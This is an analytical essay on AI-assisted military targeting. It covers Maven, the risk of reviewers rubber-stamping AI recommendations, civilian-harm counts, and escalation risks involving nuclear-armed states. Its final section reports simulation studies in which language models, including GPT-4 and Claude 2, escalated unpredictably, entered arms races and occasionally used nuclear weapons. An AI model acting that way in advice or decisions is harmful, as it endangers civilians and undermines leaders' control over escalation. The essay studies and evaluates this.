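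Supporters of these systems usually distinguish between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that this distinction is critical. In practice, the two become the same once reviewers stop finding anything to reject, because every AI recommendation is then approved.

### Slower queues, other evidence and planted errors

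A headquarters could limit how many nominations each reviewer receives. At half an hour each, a reviewer can handle 16 in an eight-hour shift, and the rest would wait. Launchers about to fire would need a separate, faster queue, or the limit would lead to deaths. Staff would be tempted to mark every target as urgent, so an overseer should ask what share of nominations went through the fast queue and how many of those were buildings. Without a limit, the reviewers' pace depends on the software's output, though a limit alone doesn't guarantee careful work.

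Reviewers could also record their own reading of an image before they see the software's label. This would take perhaps a minute for each nomination, or about 17 hours for 1,000. It wouldn't catch an error that isn't visible in the image, such as not knowing that the shed had been sold.

Catching that kind of error requires separate evidence. The July bill tries to require it, but its wording may not achieve this. The database entry for the Minab school was a "non-AI source", and it would have wrongly confirmed that the building was military. A better rule would require recent evidence that doesn't come from the same record as the nomination. Staff may not always be able to get it, especially in places that no drone can reach. In that case, the officer approving the strike should at least know that it is based on a single source.

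Planting errors is the most direct way to find out whether reviewers catch them. Airports already do this by adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays of real bags. A targeting headquarters could add invented target nominations to the review queue, each clearly wrong on careful inspection, and count how many the reviewers reject. Fifty would be enough for a useful answer. If reviewers caught 40, the true catch rate would probably lie between about 67% and 89%. If they caught only 20, it would probably lie between about 28% and 54%, and commanders would know they had a serious problem.

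A planted nomination could lead to a real strike if it were mistaken for a genuine one. The system would have to block it from ever reaching a weapon, and it would be safer to start in exercises or with copies of old target lists. The planted cases must also resemble real mistakes. If they all show tractors labelled as tanks, reviewers will get better at catching that error but not necessarily others. Some cases should be sites whose use has changed, with the evidence placed where a diligent officer would look.

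The results would also help an overseer interpret the rejection rate. If 10% of nominations are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those, they should reject about 8% of the list. A rate of 0.5% could mean that the software rarely makes mistakes or that the reviewers approve almost anything, and testing the reviewers with planted errors would show which.

An officer who finds an error must be able to act on it. A reviewer whose superior wants 300 strikes by evening may hesitate to reject one. Rejecting it would be easier if she reported to someone who isn't responsible for the number of strikes, and if overruling her required a signed, written reason. An overseer could ask to see the last 20 target nominations that a junior reviewer tried to stop, and what happened to each.

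## Measuring what the strikes did

Planted errors show how often reviewers catch mistakes, but not how many real strikes went wrong. To measure that, someone has to find out what each strike did. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine decides.

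In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and software that copies existing tasks can produce the same errors faster. Unless an armed force checks its strikes afterwards, it can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. If staff record a strike on the shed of irrigation pipe as a hit on a rocket unit, developers may use the image, with the trailers labelled "launcher", to train the next version.

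### Three questions about one strike

Suppose the air force bombs that shed and hits the chosen point. A satellite image of the hole in the roof can confirm this within hours.

In this case, the target record was wrong about what the place was. Analysts can't establish that from the same image and would need photographs from the ground, intercepted calls or reports from the town.

If a strike was meant to stop rockets falling on a city, someone has to count the rockets over the following weeks to know whether it served its purpose. An official who calls a strike "precise" may mean only that the weapon hit its aim point, as the missiles at Minab apparently did.

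A strike can do well on all three and still kill many civilians. In April 2025, American strikes hit the Yemeni port of Ras Isa, which had been correctly identified as a port. Airwars reports in *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) that the Pentagon has since accepted that the strikes killed 80 civilians, and that most of the dead worked at the port. An assessment therefore also has to count the people harmed.

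The civilian death toll depends heavily on who counts it. Airwars documented at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents during that campaign in Yemen. The Pentagon accepted 153 deaths in three incidents, all of which Airwars had referred to it. Zahn (2026) points out in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* that this leaves dozens of victims unaccounted for. The Pentagon counted 80 deaths at the port, close to Airwars' minimum of 84, and five in a strike on a house in Sanaa, where Airwars counted three or four.

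This agreement is a good reason to take Airwars' counts seriously elsewhere, although the incidents the Pentagon accepted may be the best documented. New York Times reporters who visited the sites of earlier strikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan found hundreds of deaths missing from the military's figures.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The only public attempt to compare civilian harm before and after Maven also uses Airwars' records. Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by American special forces, in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book. Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), published with the news site The Intercept on 18 November, compares the two years before that month with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the figures, from which deaths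 per strike can be calculated.

| Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths roughly tripled, but there were also 2.4 times as many strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and 19 to a higher average number of deaths per strike. One or two strikes that killed many civilians could account for those 19.

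The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 14% (9 of 64) to about 20% (31 of 153). If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap this wide about one time in four. The figures are therefore weak evidence that strikes became more dangerous to civilians, whatever the cause.

There were other likely causes too. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and used more private contractors. The strikes may also have moved to more populated areas. Airwars could partly separate the effects of the looser rules from those of the software by looking at the months between the rule change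 and Maven's arrival, but there may have been too few strikes in that period to support a firm conclusion.

However, the looser rules may not explain all the additional strikes, because Maven was meant to find more targets and speed up the targeting cycle. If Maven contributed to the increase, some of the 35 deaths are part of its effect, even if each strike was as careful as before.

The biggest gap is that the number of strikes Maven assisted remains classified, as *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) notes. Suppose Maven assisted 30 of the 153 strikes. If it doubled the risk to civilians in those 30, the share of harmful strikes would rise from 14% to about 17%. If it halved the risk, the share would fall to about 13%. Neither change could be distinguished from chance in a sample this small.

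Maven's early detections in Somalia were often wrong, although its developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars. Manson adds that mistakes there carried lower operational risks, though the risk to Somalis was presumably no lower.

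Shabibi concedes that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible". His headline is accurate about the order of events, and he is right that the figures contain no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but they don't show that it increased harm either. Repeating the study for 2026 would be even harder. US Africa Command has acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia so far this year, but it stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026).

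### The van at Barisha

A single well-documented strike can sometimes be more informative than a total. On 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their sensors were pointed at the compound. According to Shabibi, who relies on Manson's book for the account of Maven's role, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

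The strikes killed two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their passenger, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost his right arm. He told NPR that they worked at an olive press and that his friends were driving him home by the shortest route, not knowing that Baghdadi was a few hundred yards away. Michigan Public reported that seven relatives said the dead men ran a van service and had no connection to any armed group.

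The official explanation changed. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said days later that the van had "displayed hostile intent" and come towards the force. An unnamed official then said that, according to initial reports, the van had fired on American helicopters. In June 2020 a military review instead concluded that the men posed a threat because they had ignored warning fire. NPR's analysis found that the shots had given them little warning.

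The pilot thought he saw explosions from the van, which might have meant weapons, and fired a rocket at the men as they fled. The review could not confirm what caused the explosions, and there is no record that anyone from the Pentagon contacted Barakat, according to NPR (2023). The review still found that the raid had harmed no civilians.

One reason was that the photographs from NPR and Airwars lacked metadata, the information in an image file about when and where the picture was taken. The armed forces seem never to have required metadata before, according to Just Security. The Pentagon later opened a second review but has not released the results.

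Barakat's account is more convincing because several people support it and the official reasons kept changing. Lewis called the case a misidentification. A van approaching a raid at night would worry any commander. The Pentagon could strengthen its case by releasing the surveillance footage it said it would examine.

If Manson is right about Maven's role, the software correctly detected a vehicle that people had missed. A test of precision and recall would count this as a success. But Maven could not determine who was inside, and the detection gave the commander one more possible threat to deal with and little time to investigate. Without the detection, the van might have driven past unharmed.

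### The claim that AI protects civilians

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's "superior technology" is critical to protecting civilians in war. Time's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links the company's focus on civilian protection to the challenge it faces in a divided Washington. The claim could be true even if Palantir has a commercial or political motive for making it, but the company's statement included no figures.

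Some evidence supports this. Maven found the shepherd much faster than an analyst did. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence also used Maven to develop a tool that gives commanders a fuller picture of civilians in an area. A defence official called the tool a "better layer of protection" in The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). In an Army exercise, a separate AI assistant cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97%.

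At that rate, a ten-hour assessment would take 18 minutes. This could matter a great deal, since an assessment can protect people only if it arrives before the strike. But it is another measure of speed. To measure accuracy, the Army could compare the assistant's list of schools and clinics with one that specialists had several days to prepare, and count the sites the assistant missed.

One reason for the lack of better evidence, according to Lewis, is that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so suppliers don't build them. Software designed to look for civilians can probably reduce harm, but that is little reason to expect the same from software designed to find more targets. The Somali figures are slight evidence against a large general benefit, because a sharp fall in harm across most strikes would probably have shown up in them, unless the looser rules obscured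 it.

### The offices that checked

The Pentagon had been building an organisation that could have answered some of these questions. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command at the time, told NPR (2025) that the work began under the first Trump administration, during the campaign against Islamic State. A 2022 action plan set 133 tasks. According to ProPublica, about 200 people worked on them, including staff at the combatant commands who assessed reports of civilian harm. The Center was meant to train the commands, analyse harm and spread lessons from earlier mistakes.

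A database of civilian-harm reports in a standard form was due on 1 October 2025. A DoD Inspector General evaluation (2026) found that the Army had completed three of the database's five development stages when it stopped funding the work. The Army also stopped paying instructors for "red team" courses, which train people to challenge a plan's assumptions and help prevent mistaken identification.

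The cuts began in early 2025. Defense Secretary Hegseth had asked senior commanders about ending the programme, expecting them to share his view that it was "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality". They advised him to keep it, according to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). The Center shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year.

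Federal law still requires the Pentagon to run the Center and to have a policy on civilian casualties. The DoD Inspector General warned that the department might not be complying with that policy. Lawmakers said at a hearing that the cutbacks broke the law, Army Times (2026) reported. The Pentagon's policy chief partly accepted the Inspector General's findings but rejected the recommendation to write a plan for complying.

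The programme had problems before the cuts. By February 2025 it had mostly completed seven of its 11 objectives and fully completed none. Many parts of the department struggled to hire qualified people, and the committee in charge tracked progress poorly. These problems were reasons to manage the programme better, but ending the database was a poor saving because it would have held much of the evidence needed to judge far more expensive targeting software. Officers from the Joint Staff and the combatant commands also argued for the work on purely military grounds, saying that misidentified targets waste munitions and that civilian casualties can prolong a war.

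The effect was clear in Iran. Admiral Cooper said in May that he knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation from the use of 13,629 munitions, and that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents there, according to The Intercept. Because almost no one was left to investigate, the single open investigation does not show that the other munitions harmed nobody.

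### Targets struck and aims achieved

Checking for civilian harm does not show whether the strikes served their purpose. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". He argues that they count targets struck and pay too little attention to whether the strikes serve the country's aims.

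American forces hit about 13,000 targets in the first weeks of the war with Iran. In June, *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* (Turse, 2026) found that the president had achieved none of his stated goals. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list "had been mostly exhausted". Yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers using the Strait of Hormuz.

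The title of O'Connor's article blames AI, but the former officials in it say the systems largely did what their designers programmed them to do. Heavy bombing also failed to bring clear victories in Korea and Vietnam, long before Maven. The outcome in Iran therefore doesn't show that the software chose the wrong targets. The war went on despite a very high count of targets, which shows that such a count is a poor measure of progress.

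Such a count can also distort what a staff does. A headquarters that reports its daily total to Washington has a reason to bomb ten empty sheds rather than spend a day finding one launcher. It would be better for planners to write down a checkable purpose for each strike, such as "no launches from this base for 14 days". Analysts would then check on day 15. They should also look at similar bases that nobody attacked, because some of those would have stayed quiet too.

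### What a fair comparison would need

A fair before-and-after comparison needs one record for every strike, with the same fields whether or not AI played a part:

- date, general location, type of target, and how many people live nearby
- the rules in force, the rank of the person who approved the strike, and the time available
- what the software did (found the site, ranked it, matched a weapon or only displayed it) and which version did it
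- the chosen point, the point the weapon hit, and what was really there
- civilians killed and injured, with the sources for the count
- the purpose of the strike and what happened afterwards

The data should also cover target nominations that staff rejected. If the software reveals a clinic and the commander cancels the attack, the benefit will not appear in a list of strikes.

Most of these details could stay secret if independent assessors had access to them. The assessors should judge the harm without knowing which strikes involved AI, and put the same effort into each case. They should report both harm per strike and total harm, because a system that made each strike 20% less harmful but doubled the number of strikes would raise total harm by 60%.

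As with predictive maintenance, the comparison would be much stronger if some units got a new version of the software a few months before others. Suppose the share of strikes that harm civilians rises from 14% to 20% in units with the new version, and from 14% to 19% in similar units without it. Looser rules or harder fighting would probably explain most of the rise, and the software would account for at most about one percentage point.

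To have a good chance of detecting a change from 14% to 20%, assessors would also need about 600 strikes in each group, far more than Somalia had. Detecting a fall in risk from 2% to 1% would take about 2,300 in each group. At four hours per strike, checking all 4,600 would take about a year for ten people, the size of Central Command's civilian-harm team before the cuts.

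## How much surer to be when a nuclear-armed state is involved

An error rate of 2% may be fine for forecasting demand for fuel pumps but far too high for a strike that could start a war. A short calculation shows how much surer a commander should be as the potential harm from a mistake rises.

### The threshold for acting

Acting on correct intelligence brings a benefit B, and acting on wrong intelligence does harm C, both measured against doing nothing. If the intelligence has a probability p of being right, the expected benefit of acting is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × C. The benefit outweighs the harm only if p is greater than C/(B + C).

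| Cost of a wrong action, compared with the benefit of a right one | Act only if the probability of being right exceeds | Wrong actions allowed in 10,000 | Flawless test cases needed to show this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 5,000 | 5 |
| 9 times | 90% | 1,000 | About 30 |
| 99 times | 99% | 100 | About 300 |
| 9,999 times | 99.99% | 1 | About 30,000 |

A staff that gets one nomination in ten wrong just meets the standard if a mistaken strike does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good. If the harm were 99 times as great as the good, the staff would have to eliminate 90% of its errors, and at 9,999 times it would have to eliminate 99.9%, even though the software and the kind of target were the same.

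Extra evidence can close the gap if it is independent. A report with a 90% chance of being right has odds of 9 to 1. A good check might be 20 times as likely to confirm a true report as a false one, which would raise the odds to 180 to 1. A second check like this would raise them to 3,600 to 1, and a third to 72,000 to 1, which is above 99.99%. Three copies of the same database entry would leave the odds at 9 to 1 because they add no new evidence.

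### Guesses, delays and missing tests

Nobody can measure C when it includes a possible war. Two officers may agree about the evidence and still disagree about acting, because one puts the harm from a mistake at 99 times the benefit and the other at 9,999 times. The formula makes this disagreement explicit but can't settle it. Political leaders should decide it, not the supplier who sets the default cut-off on a confidence score.

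Waiting can also do harm. If the six trailers in the yard were launchers about to fire on a city, waiting would mean many deaths. Call that harm L. The threshold then falls to C/(B + C + L). With C at 99 times B and L at 900 times B, the threshold drops from 99% to about 10%, and a commander should act on quite weak evidence. For a slow cargo ship, L is close to zero.

The requirements in the last column of the table are the hardest to meet. No navy has searched 30,000 ships for nuclear components, and a laboratory test with 30,000 invented manifests would show only how well the system handles invented manifests. Anyone who claims 99.99% reliability for such a judgement is therefore relying on an assumption.

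It may be easier to choose a less drastic action. Following a suspect ship to port, or asking its owner for the papers, does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. If the milder action lowers C to nine times B, being 90% sure is enough.

### How a local mistake spreads

The calculation so far holds only if a correct strike does some good. But if the trailers really were launchers, and the neighbour could arm them with nuclear warheads, destroying them might frighten its government far more than destroying irrigation pipe would. B could then be negative, and no degree of accuracy would justify the strike.

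*Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) uses a distinction from a 2008 RAND study. Escalation is deliberate if a state knowingly crosses a line to gain an advantage. It is accidental if it results from something unplanned, such as a technical failure or a misidentified target. It is inadvertent if the state does what it meant to do but fails to foresee how threatening the other side will find it. Bombing the pipe would be an accident, which more accurate software can prevent. Greater accuracy would not prevent inadvertent escalation, such as bombing real launchers to protect a city without realising that the neighbour would see the start of a disarming attack.

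A mistaken strike can also escalate because the attacker doesn't know it made a mistake. If the attacker hits a farm but records a hit on a rocket unit, the neighbour sees an unprovoked attack and fires back. The attacker considers that response excessive and moves on to striking radars and headquarters.

Strikes on radars and headquarters are especially dangerous because some of these sites serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An early-warning satellite that watches for nuclear missiles may also help track conventional ones. An enemy who blinds it to win a conventional battle also makes it harder for its owner to detect a nuclear attack. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls such strikes "incidental attacks" because the damage to the nuclear system is a side effect. He adds that the United States reduced the number of back-ups in its nuclear command system after the Cold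 War to save money, so each loss would matter more.

Acton's *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) describes several ways in which an attack on a satellite could lead to nuclear war. The target may take the loss as preparation for a nuclear attack, or fear losing its weapons unless it uses them soon. A country that plans to destroy enemy missiles before they are launched, as the United States does, may also worry that its chance to do so is disappearing. Acton thinks that American strikes of that kind would almost certainly fail to disarm Russia or China, but that leaders might still be reluctant to give up the option.

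Targeting software could make incidental attacks on nuclear systems more common even if it made no errors. Command-and-control and air-defence sites made up about a quarter of the American targets in Iran, which has no nuclear weapons. A target list for a war with China or Russia, ranked the same way, would put many systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces near the top because they matter so much in conventional fighting. The software would account for a radar's nuclear role only if someone had entered it in the target record and set a rule for handling it. An overseer could ask whether the record has a field for nuclear role, and who must approve a strike when it is filled in. Acton recommends making one senior official responsible for these risks across war planning and procurement, which a country can do without other countries' agreement.

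Faster targeting also leaves less time for diplomacy. If a staff needs two days to prepare its next 1,000 targets, both governments have two days to call each other. If software does the work in an afternoon, they lose most of that time unless leaders choose to wait.

### If the Americans had boarded the Chinese ship

The false report about nuclear components would have sent armed sailors onto a ship belonging to a nuclear power. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. Several things would have had to go wrong, one after another, for that to happen.

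A crew member might have resisted, and somebody might have died. The United States, still believing its report, would have kept searching and might have announced that it had caught China smuggling nuclear parts. China might have sent a warship or seized an American vessel nearer home. Fighting between the two navies could then have spread to the shared satellites and radars that Acton worries about.

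Some invented numbers show how much the conclusion depends on guesses. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a death, a 10% chance that a death leads to armed Chinese retaliation, a 5% chance that retaliation leads to a wider war, and a 5% chance of nuclear use in such a war. The overall risk of nuclear use is then 1 in 20,000. If a nuclear war would be two million times as bad as stopping one shipment would be good, this risk alone adds 100 to C and puts the threshold at about 99%. Doubling all four guesses raises the threshold to 99.94%, and halving them lowers it to 86%.

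People could also have stopped at any link. The boarding party might have found nothing, apologised and left. In 1993, American officials insisted that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was taking chemical-weapon ingredients to Iran. Inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none, and China responded with an angry protest. In 1999, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency. Three people died. China suspended military talks with Washington but did not retaliate by force.

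Interceptions have also become routine. Between July and late November 2026, American forces enforcing the blockade of Iran turned back 158 merchant ships and disabled six, according to Xinhua's *U.S. says it disabled merchant ship attempting to breach blockade on Iran* (2026). AFP's *US forces board sanctioned tanker in Indian Ocean* reports that in June they boarded a tanker under US sanctions for carrying Iranian oil to China. The National Security Journal describes an earlier raid on cargo bound from China to Iran.

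These precedents are weaker than they look. The tanker was stateless, the last ship disabled in November flew the flag of Palau, and nobody could verify the flag of the ship in the earlier raid. China has less reason to fight over vessels that aren't its own. Even so, a protest and an embarrassed apology were by far the most likely results of a wrongful boarding, and "almost started a war" probably overstates the danger. The stronger criticism is that the Americans nearly took even a small risk of war over a claim that an analyst could have checked in two hours.

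### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May it struck nine sites it described as terrorist infrastructure. Over four days, India used cruise missiles against Pakistan and Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India, both for the first time. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) puts the death toll below 200.

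Neither side seems to have come close to using nuclear weapons. According to the Stimson Center, open nuclear threats were rarer than in many of their earlier crises. Pakistan did announce a meeting of the body that controls its arsenal, which BBC's *How real is the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan?* (2025) interprets as a calculated reminder. McClafferty, who interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former officers from the two countries, concludes that both sides saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first and thought they could control the escalation, which encouraged them to take greater risks with conventional weapons. Ifri's *Stability Under Pressure* (2026) similarly suggests that India is testing how far it can go, on the assumption that Pakistan will absorb the punishment.

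That confidence may have been excessive. The Stimson Center finds that each side's choices sometimes surprised the other, and that each probably saw some responses as escalation when the other meant them as proportionate. On 10 May, India hit Nur Khan, an air base near the headquarters of the organisation that looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons. An aide to Pakistan's prime minister later claimed that the armed forces had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming BrahMos cruise missile was nuclear, according to The Week's *Did BrahMos attack on Nur Khan set off nuclear alarms in Pakistan?* (2025).

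*Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* calls the 45-second figure unverified, and the aide had an interest in making India look reckless. But the figure isn't absurd, because a BrahMos flies about a kilometre a second, so a radar that detected it 40 kilometres away would give about 40 seconds of warning. *Crisis by Confusion*, from the Pakistani think tank CISS, argues that Pakistan can't safely assume that a BrahMos in flight is conventional. Still, Pakistan didn't have to decide within 45 seconds whether to launch a nuclear weapon. A single missile could not have destroyed its whole arsenal, so it could wait for the missile to land and see whether it was nuclear.

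Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni of the Indian Army told reporters that 23 software applications had combined sensor data, assessed threats and helped with precision targeting during Operation Sindoor, always with a "human in the loop". ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation* reports that a model trained on 26 years of data predicted where a gun or missile unit would be with 94% accuracy. Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), covering the same briefing, gives "over 90 per cent" for a system that tracks Pakistani sensors. The two reports also disagree on whether a weather application forecast 48 or 72 hours ahead.

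Neither explains how the army measured accuracy. If 94% of the predicted positions were right, the system would pass the threshold as long as a mistake did less than about 16 times as much harm as a correct strike did good. That accuracy might be enough for shelling a gun position on the border, but it would be far too low for choosing a target beside a nuclear headquarters. Nothing suggests that software chose Nur Khan, however. India meant to hit that base, so the danger was inadvertent escalation, which a more accurate model would not have reduced.

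There is no good evidence that AI made the crisis worse or better, but faster software could matter in the next one. Both sides thought they could control events partly because they had time to consider each step. McClafferty lists short decision times among the conditions that take control away from leaders, and in such a crisis war can start through miscalculation even if nobody wants it.

### Ukraine's strike on Russian bombers, June 2025

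On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones smuggled into the country and launched from commercial lorries, as CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* recounts. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. These included strategic bombers and A-50 radar planes, according to Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation*. The bombers are a clear case of shared systems because they launch conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities and also form part of Russia's nuclear forces.

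In Ukraine's account, developers trained the recognition software on old bombers at a museum in Poltava (United24 Media, *Inside Ukraine's AI Drone Strike That Cost Russia $7 Billion*). Operators flew the drones, but some lost their signal and continued by themselves along planned routes, as the SBU explained in Firstpost's *Ukraine releases new footage of daring AI drone strikes* (2025). This was autonomy in a weapon rather than decision support. Public accounts don't include how many drones finished the attack alone or whether any hit the wrong target.

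Ukraine's leaders also could not have called off a drone once it had lost its signal and was flying itself, even if they had learned halfway through the attack that nuclear warheads were beside one of the bombers.

CSIS warned at the time that Russia might make nuclear threats if it thought the West was involved. Russia's published doctrine lists attacks that would undermine its nuclear response among the possible grounds for using nuclear weapons. But Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones. One likely reason is that the attack left its submarines and land-based missiles, which carry most of its nuclear force, untouched, so it had no reason to fear losing the ability to retaliate. Similar damage to a country that keeps a small arsenal mainly on aircraft could be much more dangerous.

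### Software that finds mobile missiles and submarines

Countries put nuclear missiles on lorries and submarines so that an enemy can't destroy them all at once. Software that searches satellite images for hidden launchers could weaken that protection. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Chinese company MizarVision claims it can follow the transport of American medium-range missiles in Asia "in real time" and that it exposed the refuelling patterns of American carrier groups. The company doesn't disclose where its data come from and has an obvious reason to exaggerate. The American missiles are conventional, but the same methods would work on nuclear ones.

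Finding most of the launchers isn't enough for an attacker. If a country has 100 and the software locates each with 90% probability, ten will survive on average, and the chance of finding all 100 is about 1 in 38,000. At 99% per launcher, the chance is only 37%. The chance passes 90% only when the software finds each launcher 99.9% of the time. Because the launchers move, the attacker would also need all their positions at the same moment. Camouflage and decoys would make the task harder.

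So a successful disarming strike remains very unlikely, but the state that owns the launchers can't see the attacker's error rate. It may know only that the other side keeps finding them. It might then move them more often, put them on alert or let commanders in the field fire without waiting for orders. Those steps would protect the weapons but make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

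China has hundreds of ground-launched missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. A program that identifies launchers with perfect precision and recall still can't tell from an image which kind of warhead a missile carries. An American commander hunting missiles that threaten ships could therefore destroy nuclear ones by accident.

Reliable tracking of submarines would matter even more, since several nuclear powers depend on them to survive a first strike. There seems to be no public evidence that AI can track them reliably. Better software may pick out faint signals that people miss, but only if the sensors have recorded those signals.

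### The case that leaders will hold back

Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, reject most of this concern. They argue that "use it or lose it" is a false choice, because a government that fears for its weapons can also negotiate, fight on with conventional forces, send submarines to sea or hide its missiles in tunnels. Launching a nuclear weapon would be close to the worst option, because it would invite the attack the government feared. They also point out that Russia regularly flies nuclear-capable bombers near NATO countries, and that no serious Western analyst would advise a president to respond with a nuclear strike. They see no reason to expect leaders in Moscow or Beijing to be more reckless.

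This is a good argument against the idea that a damaged radar leads almost automatically to nuclear war. Belgrade, Nur Khan and the Russian bombers all support it. So does the case from March 2022, when India fired a BrahMos missile into Pakistan by mistake and Pakistan protested but did not fire back.

Kroenig and Massa's argument is less convincing about large wars between great powers. Acton worries that leaders who have lost some of their sensors will misunderstand what is happening, and a list of better options is of limited use to a leader who believes missiles are already on their way. Kroenig and Massa reply that anyone who assumes leaders are irrational can explain a nuclear attack by anything, including "because it is Tuesday". But a leader can reason well from bad information. Kroenig and Massa also concede that alerts and delegated launch authority could plausibly raise the risk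 of an accident. In *Entanglement*, the Russian specialists Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov warn that politicians and officers underrate the danger because they firmly believe that escalation would be deliberate.

History supports the sceptics, but less strongly than they suggest. India and Pakistan have had six militarised crises since their nuclear tests in 1998 without a major war (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Six is a small sample. Even if each crisis had carried a 39% chance of nuclear war, there would have been a 5% chance of getting through all six without one. The true risk is surely far lower, but the count alone can't show that. The evidence comes from what leaders said and did in those crises.

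Better information could also help leaders hold back. If software had shown Pakistan within a minute that the explosion at Nur Khan was conventional, its commanders would have had less to fear. In the invented war, a program that compares images could show the air force that the neighbour's launchers had returned to their garrison, or that one of the air force's own strikes had hit a farm. The government could then admit the mistake before the neighbour retaliated. Two senior officers agreed the May 2025 ceasefire over a hotline, with American help, and such calls go better when both sides know what the missiles hit.

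Reassuring reports can also be wrong. A program might report that the launchers are in their garrison when the neighbour has left decoys there and driven the real ones into a forest. The same threshold applies to that report, but C is now the harm from standing down in the face of a real attack. A country whose weapons would survive a first strike could withstand that mistake much better than one whose weapons would not, so it has more time to wait for a second picture.

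## How language models behave in simulated crises

In the invented war, a minister who hears that the neighbour's launchers have left their garrison might ask a language model whether to strike, wait or phone the neighbour. No public evidence shows that any government has taken such advice in a nuclear crisis. But American military staffs already use language models in Maven to rank targets, and an officer with an account could ask one the minister's question today. Researchers have therefore had models act as leaders or advisers in simulated crises and recorded what they chose.

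### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight invented countries over 14 turns, with one model playing all eight. Each turn, a country chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Each simulation began either in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. The researchers graded the actions by severity to calculate an escalation score, so a country could escalate without attacking anyone.

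All five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated to some extent, often in sudden and hard-to-predict ways. They entered arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). No people played the same game, so the results can't show whether human leaders would have done better.

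In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with human experts in a crisis game. They recruited 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, to advise an American president during a simulated clash with Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The teams had two moves and 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams in the same crisis, playing 80 games for each set-up.

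GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The two newer models were more likely than the experts to let an AI weapon pick targets, but all three models were more likely to order crews to hold fire unless fired upon. Later papers often cite the study as proof that models are more aggressive than people, but this leaves out the hold-fire result.

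The models were poor at playing different kinds of people. Making the simulated advisers pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" had no significant effect on their decisions, and their discussions kept up what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". A military staff using these models to simulate a reckless enemy leader would have learned very little. All the models in both studies are now obsolete, but few later studies include an equivalent comparison with humans.

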